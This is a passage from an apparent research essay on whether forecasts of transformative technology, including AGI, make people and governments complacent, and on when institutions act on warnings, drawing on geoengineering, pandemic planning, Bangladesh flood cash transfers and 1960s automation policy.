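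In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) offered more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere paid for more offsets than those who hadn't. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the participants gave up real money. Austin and Converse (2021), in *In search of weakened resolve*, ran eight studies and also found little sign that learning about climate engineering weakens people's commitment to cutting emissions.

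The conflict may be partly due to differences between the technologies. A machine that removes carbon sounds reassuring. Spraying particles into the sky sounds desperate, and people may infer that the situation is worse than they had thought. If so, the effect of an AI forecast would depend on whether it sounds reassuring, like "AI will give us fusion power", or desperate, like "only superintelligence can save us now". Jack Clark's pairing of great wealth with great peril could reassure listeners, alarm them, or reassure some and alarm others.

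Neither kind of experiment deals with officials, who may respond to what they think the public will do. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) studied this in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, in which groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to reducing emissions. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less, so many refused to use it, which left everyone worse off.

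The players were not real officials, but the game shows that fear of complacency can itself do harm. A government that keeps quiet about a promising technology because it expects the public to relax if told may lose the technology's benefits and gain nothing in return.

### Thirty years of promised technology

Finding out whether governments become complacent over decades requires historical evidence, because experiments on individuals cannot show this. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) covers the history of international climate policy from around the 1992 Rio summit to the years after the 2015 Paris Agreement.

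Climate negotiators changed how they expressed their targets several times. They first aimed to stabilize the climate, then to cut emissions by some percentage, then to keep carbon dioxide below a set concentration, then to stay within a total carbon budget, and finally to keep the global temperature below a limit. Different technologies seemed promising in each period: first efficiency and nuclear power, then carbon capture at power stations, then plant-based energy combined with carbon storage, and most recently solar geoengineering and machines that remove carbon from the air.

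McLaren and Markusson argue that each new promise of a climate technology made climate change seem less urgent, which let governments put off difficult measures. Computer models contributed to the delay, because a model that includes large-scale carbon removal after 2050 can show a country meeting its temperature target with modest emissions cuts today. When a technology failed to arrive on the promised scale, a promise of another technology followed.

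This is the evidence closest to what critics fear about AI, since it concerns government decisions. But it shows only that promises of new technology coincided with delays in cutting emissions. Governments had many other reasons to delay. Cutting emissions is expensive, the benefits go mostly to other countries and later generations, and fossil fuel companies lobbied against it. Governments might have delayed just as long without the promises.

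Expecting a future technology could also be an excuse for delay rather than its cause. A government that has already decided to wait will look for a respectable reason, and researchers will supply models containing whatever technology makes the official target reachable. Guthrie's interest in Schmidt's argument fits this pattern.

Some promises also came true. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper, which made ambitious climate policies easier to pass. Anyone who counts only the failed promises will overestimate the harm that technological optimism does.

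A better test would compare countries. If promises cause delay, governments that built carbon removal into their plans should later have weakened or postponed other measures more than similar governments that did not. Researchers could apply the same test to AI by looking for climate, pension or public health plans that officials relaxed, citing expected advances in AI.

### Why protect a world that is about to end?

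People may also relax because they think nothing will be left to protect. The best-known study of this kind, Barker and Bearce's *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future* (2013), found that Americans who believe in Christian end-times theology are less likely than others to support policies for limiting global warming.

Their explanation is about time horizons. A voter who supports a climate policy gives something up now so that society will be better off many decades later. If she expects the Second Coming before then, she will expect that sacrifice to benefit nobody. She could care deeply about future generations and still reason this way, because she doubts that there will be any.

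According to news reports of the study, the probability of strongly supporting government action differed by about 12% after controlling for politics and demographics. That difference is noticeable, but modest if these people really do expect the world to end.

The evidence also has a serious weakness in its survey question. Barker and Bearce asked whether people agreed that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent devastation and loss of life for future generations. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, written by a researcher who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians about the end times and climate change, criticizes this question. People could reject the statement because they think the planet isn't warming, distrust the government, or think there is plenty of time. None of these views involves the Second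 Coming, and many American conservatives hold at least one of them.

Another survey from the period suggests that end-times belief need not lead people to dismiss climate change. According to Nature World News (2013), the Public Religion Research Institute found that 65% of white evangelical Protestants saw the severity of recent natural disasters as a sign of the end times. Among non-white Protestants, 75% saw it as both a sign of the end times and a result of climate change. Politics sharply divides the two groups and may explain dismissal of climate change better than end-times belief does.

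Barker and Bearce were unusual in considering how such beliefs could affect a government. They pointed out that American institutions, such as the Senate filibuster and the Electoral College, often allow a minority to block what the majority wants. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2013) reported that 76% of Republicans in Barker and Bearce's sample believed in the Second Coming. A bill to limit emissions could therefore fail even if the typical voter supported it.

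A private belief could plausibly stop a law this way, but only if the believers are numerous, belong mostly to one party, and vote as they do because of the belief. People who expect AI to destroy the world soon don't yet meet these conditions. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but being concerned about that is very different from planning on it.

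Believers don't think a government can prevent the Second Coming, and many look forward to it, whereas people who fear AI takeover usually think somebody could prevent it. Several members of the AI Futures Project expect superhuman AI within a year or so and are campaigning for a pause. They chose to work on the subject, so they are a poor guide to everyone else, but they show that expecting a threat soon can make people do more about it. Any neglect would fall on slower problems such as climate change.

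### Saving for a future that may not come

How much people save is a more direct measure of whether they expect to have a future. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), by the economist Joel Slemrod, found that Americans tended to save less when the threat of nuclear war was greater. One of his measures of the threat was the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* thinks the world is to catastrophe.

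People who expect the world to end might save less. If there is a 2% chance each year of a war that destroys everything, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody will be able to spend money put aside for 20 years, so it would be reasonable to spend some of it now.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The *Bulletin* had set the clock only about a dozen times by 1986, so it is hard to separate the clock's effect from those of inflation, taxes, interest rates and pensions, which also changed over those decades. Saving less also doesn't necessarily mean preparing less for nuclear war. Money in a pension fund does nothing to prevent a war, and a person who stopped saving could have given the money to a campaign for disarmament.

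Expectations about AI could either lower or raise saving. People who expect extinction have reason to save less, as do people who expect AI to make everybody rich. But people who expect to lose their jobs to AI and still have bills to pay have reason to save more. If a survey found no difference in saving between people who expect AGI soon and people who don't, large effects in opposite directions could be cancelling out.

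Financial markets offer some data on how people behave with money at stake. If many investors expected either extinction or enormous wealth, they would want to spend more now and lend less, which should push up long-term interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stay lower for weeks. If each release had convinced investors that AGI was near, yields should have risen instead. However, expected timelines to AGI have shortened a great deal since then.

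There is less evidence about careers. News stories about students who leave university because they expect AGI don't show how many of their classmates expect it too and stay. To test the effect fairly, researchers could ask a large group of people when they expect AGI, then track their savings and career choices for several years. They would need to adjust for working in technology, since people who do tend to expect AGI sooner and have higher incomes.

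An experiment could go further if it changed what people expect. Menon and Zhang's forecasts hardly changed expectations. But *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, by Aoki, Park and colleagues, reports randomized experiments in which people in the United States and Japan revised their expectations after receiving figures on how many jobs generative AI could replace. Researchers could use the same method with forecasts of AGI, then offer participants a choice between a small payment now and a larger one in ten years.

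Even a large effect on households would not show that governments behave the same way. A state pension fund has to collect contributions whatever its managers expect, and officials have to budget for future years even if they think the world will end first. Optimism about technology could affect public finances more easily than pessimism, because governments rely partly on growth forecasts when deciding how much they can borrow. A finance minister who believed Clark's growth forecast could put off an unpopular tax rise and expect growth from AI to pay the debt. That would be the same bet Schmidt makes about carbon, applied to public debt. Auditors could check for it by comparing the growth that a treasury assumes from AI with independent forecasts.

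## When do institutions act on a warning?

Governments and aid agencies act on a warning most reliably when they have decided in advance what they will do, who can order it and where the money will come from. Without these arrangements, even a warning that everyone accepts may lead to little more than a plan. The best evidence comes from wars, floods and pandemics, because researchers can compare the warnings officials received with what those officials did next.

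### Why do good warnings go unheeded?

The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a disaster a "predictable surprise" when some people knew that a problem was getting worse and would probably become a crisis, but leaders gave it low priority or responded too slowly (summarized in MDWiki's *Predictable surprise*). Fixing such a problem usually means spending a lot now for a benefit that comes later.

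Bazerman and Watkins divide a successful response into recognition, prioritization and mobilization, according to West in *Best In Brief*. Officials can fail to notice a threat, notice it but put other business first, or decide to act and then fail to organize the work. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman said that busy people who see something puzzling often avoid learning more because they expect bad news. He thinks leaders who miss a threat have often half-noticed it. The article also mentions organizational and political causes, and its examples are the failures of US airline security on 11 September 2001 and the New Orleans levees during Hurricane Katrina.

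As with *Challenger*, people remember these warnings because a disaster followed. Suppose a foreign ministry receives 100 warnings of war in a year and four of those wars break out. Investigators will later find four correct warnings in the files, but officials had to pick them out from the other 96. By the cost-loss rule, a 4% chance of mass killing could justify a cheap precaution in all 100 cases, such as sending observers, but it would be much harder to justify sending troops every time.

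Christoph Meyer, who studies international relations, also had doubts about the claim that governments ignore plenty of good warnings. He wondered whether researchers were exaggerating the quality of the warnings and underestimating how hard it is to know whom to believe (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*). *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) argued that the research put too much weight on political will and did not distinguish clearly enough between signs of a conflict and warnings. For example, a report that a militia is buying weapons is a sign, while a message telling a minister that the militia will probably attack civilians within weeks is a warning.

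In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) treated warnings as attempts to persuade. They studied how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The factors they considered included the type of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it. The *Challenger* engineers, for instance, gave a specific warning with an easy remedy, but the managers they warned could overrule them.

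The comparison can help explain why some warnings persuaded people and others did not. Because all four conflicts turned violent, it cannot show how often persuasive warnings were wrong.

### What voters reward

Officials who believe a warning may still have little to gain by acting on it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness.

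Healy and Malhotra combined federal spending records with estimates of disaster damage and county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before an election. They then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed when spending in the same county rose or fell, after adjusting for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county and national swings between elections.

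Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the county's vote. Each extra vote cost about $27,000. The same increase in preparedness spending was estimated to lose the party about 0.2 points, but this effect was not statistically significant. The upper end of its margin of error was a gain of only about 0.1 points.

Whether voters rewarded spending seemed to depend on who received the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief that went to collective purposes such as clearing debris. The delay in benefits from projects such as flood walls, which arrive after the president has left office, does not seem to explain the pattern, because voters also failed to reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Large projects did no better than small ones. Voters may therefore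 be less short-sighted than the article's title suggests, and just more likely to notice money paid directly to people.

The comparison is observational, so political favouritism could still affect the estimate. Presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported their party, and Healy and Malhotra's adjustment for previous votes may not have fully accounted for this.

To estimate the value of preparedness, they compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage. Nationally, 1% of preparedness spending over two cycles was about $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the damage in one cycle was about $49.4 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single four-year cycle.

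A levee keeps working after four years, so Healy and Malhotra also counted the later benefits. They assumed that preparedness loses 6% of its effectiveness a year and that money could otherwise earn 4% interest. On those assumptions, a dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in total.

The standard error of the $15 estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, even if the assumptions about interest and depreciation are right. The estimate is also an average, and the next project may be less useful than those the government has already paid for. But even the bottom of the range would easily pass the cost-loss test.

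Between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the focus on relief grew partly because critics of the response to disasters such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had concentrated on failures to help the victims.

### Fifteen years of pandemic planning

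In 2005, the US government acted on a warning of pandemic influenza. That November, while a deadly strain of bird flu was spreading, President George W. Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. He argued that it would be too late to prepare once a pandemic had begun. Congress was at least partly persuaded and provided several billion dollars.

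Federal agencies also rehearsed their responses to biological threats. *Biodefense* (2021), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 74 such exercises between 2009 and 2019, each involving several agencies. Of the 71 whose scenario was known, 22 concerned influenza, 13 concerned other natural human diseases, and most of the rest involved deliberate attacks.

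The best-known exercise, Crimson Contagion, took place from 13 to 16 August 2019. Participants, including 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals, had to respond to a new bird flu that spread easily between people. HuffPost reported that the imaginary outbreak began in China and that officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the exercise, and its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes what went wrong. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. The main federal disaster fund would probably not have been available, because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. HHS would have needed more than $10 billion in new funding as soon as the virus appeared. American factories could not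 make enough vaccines, syringes or N95 masks, and imports would not have filled the gap because every country would have wanted the same supplies.

HHS dated the report's covering memo 9 December 2019, a few weeks before China reported the first cases of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about the lessons of the exercise. No administration could have built mask factories in that time, but it could have started on the legal and financial problems, which required decisions more than construction.

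A fairer criticism is that many of the problems found in Crimson Contagion were old. GAO examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks from the previous decade and found 155 areas for improvement that involved more than one agency. Of these, 54 concerned coordination and supplies, and 52 information sharing. A report on a 2010 anthrax exercise had said that states and cities needed to know what information each federal agency wanted from them, but states in Crimson Contagion were still unsure where to send information. A 2015 exercise had found that the government lacked the extra capacity to respond to a biological attack.

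An exercise works like a small, unusually specific forecast because it shows officials where their plans will fail, but often nobody was responsible for fixing the faults. GAO found that agencies did not routinely work together to track findings from exercises and look for their causes. It could obtain reports or other detailed documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For some of the others, the agency had never written a report or could not find one.

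The 19 reports were not a representative sample, and GAO did not check whether agencies had corrected each fault. Even so, officials and health-care groups described similar problems with coordination, information and supplies when COVID-19 arrived.

The planners had mostly expected influenza and got a coronavirus, but in either case hospitals need masks and HHS needs the authority to give orders. A forecast can therefore be wrong about the type of threat and still identify the right preparations, if they are general enough.

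Once people were dying, the government quickly made some of the missing arrangements, although new factories could not be built within weeks. In March 2020, President Trump declared a national emergency under the same disaster law that HHS had expected to be a problem, and Congress approved its first $8.3 billion of emergency funding, about eight weeks after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome.

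Some of the earlier planning helped during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies, and in 2020 the agency managed much of the federal money for COVID-19 vaccines. Because of the earlier warnings, the government already had an organisation with staff, a budget and experience of signing contracts with drug companies. It had much less to work with where the warnings had produced only a document.

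### Scoring countries before the test

In October 2019 an international team published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The scores covered each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease, its health system and its political risks. The United States came first and Britain second, months before COVID-19 tested the scores.

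In early tests, the Global Health Security Index did poorly at predicting how countries would handle COVID-19. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index or on the World Health Organization's assessment did not detect COVID-19 faster or have fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, a study of the mostly rich countries in the OECD, also found that index scores did not predict how well governments responded. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reviewed earlier tests and reported that most had found the index a failure, and that some had found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

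However, the result depends heavily on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with COVID-19 deaths per person in major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was 0.52, so better-prepared countries tended to have more deaths. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.) By the end of 2020, the correlation had disappeared. By July 2021 it was −0.55, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths.

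Chance and travel may explain much of the early pattern. The virus reached well-connected countries such as Italy and Britain early, before anyone knew how to treat it, and countries with good laboratories counted more deaths. By mid-2021 vaccines were available, and countries with strong health systems could distribute them. But richer countries also had higher preparedness scores and could buy vaccines sooner, so preparedness may not have caused the later correlation. Even if it did, a correlation of −0.55 means that preparedness accounted for only about 30% of the variation in death rates among these countries.

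*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2026 study, treats the index as a measure of a country's underlying capacity, separate from what its government did during the pandemic. This reading is sensible because a high score could show that a government had the means to respond, but not whether it would use them well. The United States, for instance, had some of the world's best laboratories in early 2020, but many of the first test kits its disease-control agency sent out did not work properly.

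### Paying people before the flood

Aid agencies have tried to close the gap between warning and action with forecast-based finance, in which a forecast automatically releases money for a plan agreed beforehand. The agencies first choose a trigger, an observable condition that sets off the plan, and decide who will receive help and in what form. A donor commits the money in advance. According to the Center for Global Development, this removes the delay of having to show that people are in need before raising funds.

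In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency, used a two-stage trigger to act on flood forecasts along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. The first stage, according to *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), required a forecast, ten days ahead, that the river had more than a 50% chance of exceeding its one-in-five-year flow for three days in a row. A forecast met that condition on 4 July, and WFP began phoning poor households on existing lists to check their details.

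The second stage required a forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level within five days. A forecast on 11 July met this condition and committed WFP to paying. WFP had sent money to more than half of the recipient households by 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauging station. In 2019, similar payments arrived 100 days after the flood peak.

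WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to each of 23,434 households by mobile phone. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* puts this at $53 per household, so the payments totaled roughly $1.2 million.

WFP did not have time for a randomized trial, but its choice of payment company created a comparison group. WFP could pay only households with a working account at bKash, one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile money providers. Other households on the same lists, often in the same villages, got nothing because their accounts were inactive or they used another provider. Pople and colleagues sampled 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded, and interviewed them by phone 10 to 12 weeks later.

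The table shows their main results. The figures for households selected for payment add the estimated effect to the comparison group's average.

| Outcome | Comparison households | Households selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the flood | 38% | 42% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the interview | 80% | 84% |
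| Life satisfaction, 0–10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The payments also slightly reduced losses of animals, crops and belongings. Adults did not eat significantly better three months later. In a separate survey five months after the flood, 29% of comparison households recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood. Households that WFP had selected for payment were 62% less likely to report this, which implies about 11%. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gave a reduction of 36%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

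The two groups were similar in most respects, but people in the paid households had slightly more schooling. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the results on food and life satisfaction held up, but the effects on preparation and losses were no longer statistically significant. People with working accounts may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as income.

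A more basic limitation is that the study compares households that received money early with households that received none. It shows what households gained while they would otherwise have been waiting months for help, but it cannot show how much of that gain came from receiving the money before the flood. A 2024 draft by Pople and colleagues reported a benefit from acting even one day earlier, but the published version calls its timing analysis exploratory. The clearest test would give all households the same amount and randomly assign them to receive it before or after a flood.

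There are few other good studies. Pople and colleagues mention a 2025 evaluation by Mogge, Roeckert and Kraehnert of payments to Mongolian herders before severe winter weather. They also cite a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes that found only eight impact evaluations of the emergency phase of a response.

The money may have helped partly because it acted as a warning. Only 60% of comparison households said they had received an early warning, and households that WFP had selected were slightly more likely to report one. Pople and colleagues could not separate the effect of this information from that of the cash. But a poor family that knows a flood is coming may still be unable to pay for a boat to move its goats, so a forecast that comes with money can be more useful than a forecast alone.

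False alarms also waste fairly little under this scheme, because if the river had stayed low, WFP would have given two weeks of food money to people poor enough to need it anyway. A government that builds a flood wall in the wrong place gets much less benefit from its spending.

### Do officials use better forecasts?

Forecasting tournaments have taught researchers more about accuracy than about how officials use forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, had competing teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions. The organisers scored the forecasts but not the decisions officials made after reading them. The intelligence agencies also ran an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on future events, from 2010 to 2020, but it never became a regular part of their analysis.

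Government foresight units, such as the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, are harder to assess because they mostly write scenarios, which nobody can score in the same way. A unit can count the officials who attend its workshops or ask them whether the workshops were useful. Their answers are evidence that they are aware of a risk, but several more steps are needed before a government budgets for it.

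In a better evaluation, officials would write down what they plan to spend before they see a forecast, and evaluators would later check what they spent. If a government gave the same forecast to some departments a year before others, evaluators could compare the two groups. Either method would test whether forecasts move officials across the cost-loss threshold.

### What forecasts of unprecedented change lack

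The Bangladesh trigger depended on a river that people had measured for decades. Modellers could compare old forecasts with actual floods, and aid workers knew roughly what a given water level would do to a village. Forecasters can test some predictions about AI in a similar way, such as how long a software task an AI system will be able to complete next year. But AI has never transformed a society, so nobody has a record of what harm follows from a given level of performance.

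WFP also needed only ten days' notice, because phoning people and sending them money is quick, so it could wait until the forecast was quite reliable. A new AI regulator would take much longer to set up, so a government would have to act on a less certain forecast. It would also find it harder to choose a measure that would still be useful if the forecast was wrong. Retraining workers may be worthwhile even if AI advances slowly, but an international pause on AI development would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small.

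Governments can meet some of the other conditions for action before experts agree on a date, by deciding which agency would be in charge, giving it legal powers and setting aside money. They could also tie these powers to triggers, such as a measured level of AI capability. But agreement among experts would not be enough to make governments do this. Hardly anyone in the US government doubted that another pandemic would come, yet in 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services still lacked the authority and money to lead the response.

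Elections may make governments even less likely to act on a warning. If voters respond to job losses from AI as they have responded to natural disasters, a president would gain more support by sending cheques to people who have lost their jobs than by paying for measures that would have kept them employed.

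## What did earlier forecasts of technological upheaval lead governments to do?

Forecasts of technological upheaval have mostly led governments to adopt measures that some agency, profession or industry already wanted. AI has not yet transformed a society, so the evidence comes from earlier technologies that people expected to transform or endanger one. Automation in the 1960s, machine intelligence in the 1980s, nanotechnology around 2000 and the year 2000 computer problem all prompted famous forecasts and large government programmes.

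### Automation in the 1960s

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, announced a "cybernation revolution". It argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would be able to produce almost without limit and would need less and less human labour. Because most people get their income from a job, workers replaced by machines would be unable to buy what the machines made. The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked.

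"The Triple Revolution" (1964) relied mostly on evidence about conditions at the time. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, which was unusually fast. Official unemployment had stayed at 5.5% or higher during the decade, and the paper estimated that about twice as many people wanted work as the official figures showed. It insisted that the problem was not one for "three or four generations" later, but it declined to predict the exact pace of change, so nobody could say when the forecast would have failed.

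The memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent to President Johnson on 22 March 1964 did not cause either of the main federal responses to automation. Johnson (1964), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, had already asked Congress on 9 March for a national commission on automation, and the other response, the Manpower Development and Training Act, had been law for two years.

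President Kennedy had asked for the training programme in May 1961, when unemployment was 7.1%. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014), he wanted to train several hundred thousand workers over four years to replace skills that automation and industrial change had made obsolete.

Fear of automation was only one reason for the Manpower Development and Training Act. Kremen's *MDTA*, a history for the Department of Labor, also cites memories of the Depression and worries that the United States was training too few technicians to compete with the Soviet Union. Witnesses from industry and government had told Congress in 1955 and 1960 that automation would do no lasting harm, though some expected workers to suffer in the short run. Congress therefore acted without accepting the most alarming forecasts.

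Retraining also appealed to both parties. Liberals saw it as a way to rescue people from unemployment, while conservatives hoped it would shorten the unemployment rolls and enlarge the productive workforce. The House passed the bill by 354 votes to 62.

The fiercest arguments were about who would run the programme. The American Vocational Association, a lobby for vocational teachers, had helped write an earlier Senate bill and proposed 34 amendments to Kennedy's. Kremen recounts that a Senate subcommittee accepted 20 of them and returned control of the training to the state vocational boards and the federal education department. Trade unions were worried about automation but considered retraining a low priority, and they became active mainly when the Department of Labor was about to lose control. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-415* (1962) still required the Secretary of Labor to help prevent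 or reduce automation's "undesirable manpower effects".

The mass unemployment did not arrive, and the unemployment rate had fallen to 3.8% by February 1966, when Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy*. The commission rejected the view that a glut of productivity would soon make paid work obsolete. It complained that this view "diverts attention from the real problems", an early version of the distraction hypothesis. It also rejected the complacent view that automation caused no serious problems.

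Their main argument was that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after subtracting any fall in working hours. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, while hours fall by 0.5%. Output then has to grow by more than 3% a year for unemployment to fall. If it grows by less than 3%, unemployment will rise even without a technological revolution.

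Between 1953 and 1960, American output grew by only 2.4% a year. The commissioners calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, helped later by tax cuts, and unemployment fell. Automation continued during those years, so this was a fair test of whether slow growth or automation had caused the earlier rise in unemployment. The test applied only to the near future, since Congress had asked the commissioners to look ten years ahead.

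One of the commissioners' studies examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. They concluded that most inventions likely to have a large economic effect within a decade were already in commercial development and could be identified. Planners could therefore learn a good deal about the coming decade by watching those inventions, without having to guess at future discoveries.

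The commission recommended a minimum income for families, public jobs for people who could not find other work, and 14 years of free public education. These proposals went well beyond the reassurance that some observers thought politicians wanted from the commission. The New York Review of Books described its purpose as exorcising "the specter of technological unemployment", and the historian McGee writes in *Confronting Automation* that policymakers turned to economists to address an "automation panic".

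The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress and the Ad Hoc Committee disagreed about the future, but both supported a minimum income. The commission meant it for families unable to provide for themselves, while the committee meant it for everyone. Even so, the government could have adopted a minimum income without deciding whose forecast was right, though it never did. President Nixon proposed one for families with children in 1969, and his plan passed the House but failed in the Senate.

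### Who benefited from the retraining?

The training programme grew from 59,000 participants in 1963 to 298,000 in 1967, and in the mid-1960s it cost an average of about $6,500 per participant in 1999 prices (LaLonde 2003, *Employment and Training Programs*). At first it served mainly workers who had lost their jobs to technological change. By 1966 the economy was booming, and Congress required officials to spend 65% of the money on people who were not ready to compete for jobs, many of whom had left school early.

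That change may have made the programme more useful. LaLonde reviewed four decades of American training schemes and found that they consistently improved the job prospects of poor adults. The results were unclear for displaced workers, whom the forecasts were about, and most schemes for poor young people achieved nothing. The average benefit was small because the government spent little on each person.

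The evidence on the 1962 programme is poor. Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995), in *Methods Used to Evaluate Employment and Training Programs in the Past*, explain that some early evaluators compared trainees' earnings before and after the course, but people tend to enter training when their earnings are unusually low. Someone who usually earns $5,000 a year might lose her job, earn $2,000, take a course and return to $5,000. The comparison would credit the course with a $3,000 gain even if she had learned nothing. Other evaluators compared trainees with similar workers who had no training, but people who apply for a course may be more determined than those who don't.

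A government that expects more displaced workers needs to know whether its remedy works before expanding it. Ashenfelter and Card note that about ten years after the act, Congress replaced the programme with another "despite the absence of any clear experimental test" of the original. By then officials could have randomly assigned some applicants to courses, and the results would have been useful in later scares about automation.

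### A race for thinking machines

The forecasts of the 1980s were about which country would build intelligent machines first. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which were supposed to draw conclusions from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages. The project's researchers planned to use many processors working in parallel and logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

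In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that the project could give Japan the lead in computing, and with it economic power. They called for a national response.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative the same year. In the standard account of the programme, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put its cost at about a billion dollars over the following decade. DARPA promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Its managers had wanted a large computing programme before they heard much about Japan's plans, but the Japanese project made it easier to persuade Congress to fund one.

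Britain reacted similarly. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom reported in 1982, and in 1983 the government started the Alvey programme, which spent about £350 million over five years. The state paid £200 million and companies paid most of the rest. American computer firms had meanwhile formed a joint research company, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such cooperation less risky.

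None of these programmes produced a machine that could reason like a person. Japan's researchers spent roughly $400 million and built parallel computers that worked, but few customers wanted them because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anybody. DARPA's vehicle could follow a road slowly in good conditions. Alvey helped universities and companies work together but did not save the British computer industry, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

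Spending on a technology race can be worthwhile even if the forecast behind it is wrong. DARPA's money trained researchers and supported early work on self-driving vehicles, and some of that work led to the cars that companies tested decades later. But a government could have funded the same research without believing that Japan was about to win. The forecast seems to have added urgency and ambitious military promises more than it improved the research.

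The race also did little to prepare anyone for intelligent machines. If the forecast had been right, millions of people would have needed help to find new work, and generals would have had to choose which decisions to leave to computers. Most people who raised these issues worked outside the programmes. In 1984 three members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, published a critique of Strategic Computing, arguing that software was too unreliable for the decisions the Pentagon might give it.

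A race also makes a forecast hard to check. Each government's spending was evidence only that it had found similar forecasts persuasive, but the others could cite it as proof that machine intelligence was close, much as today's AI companies cite their rivals. For better evidence, American officials could have asked whether logic programming was likely to produce intelligence, which many researchers doubted from the start.

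### Grey goo and ordinary dust

Nanotechnology is the design of materials and devices at the scale of a few billionths of a metre. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything, atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they could consume the living world, a possibility people called "grey goo".

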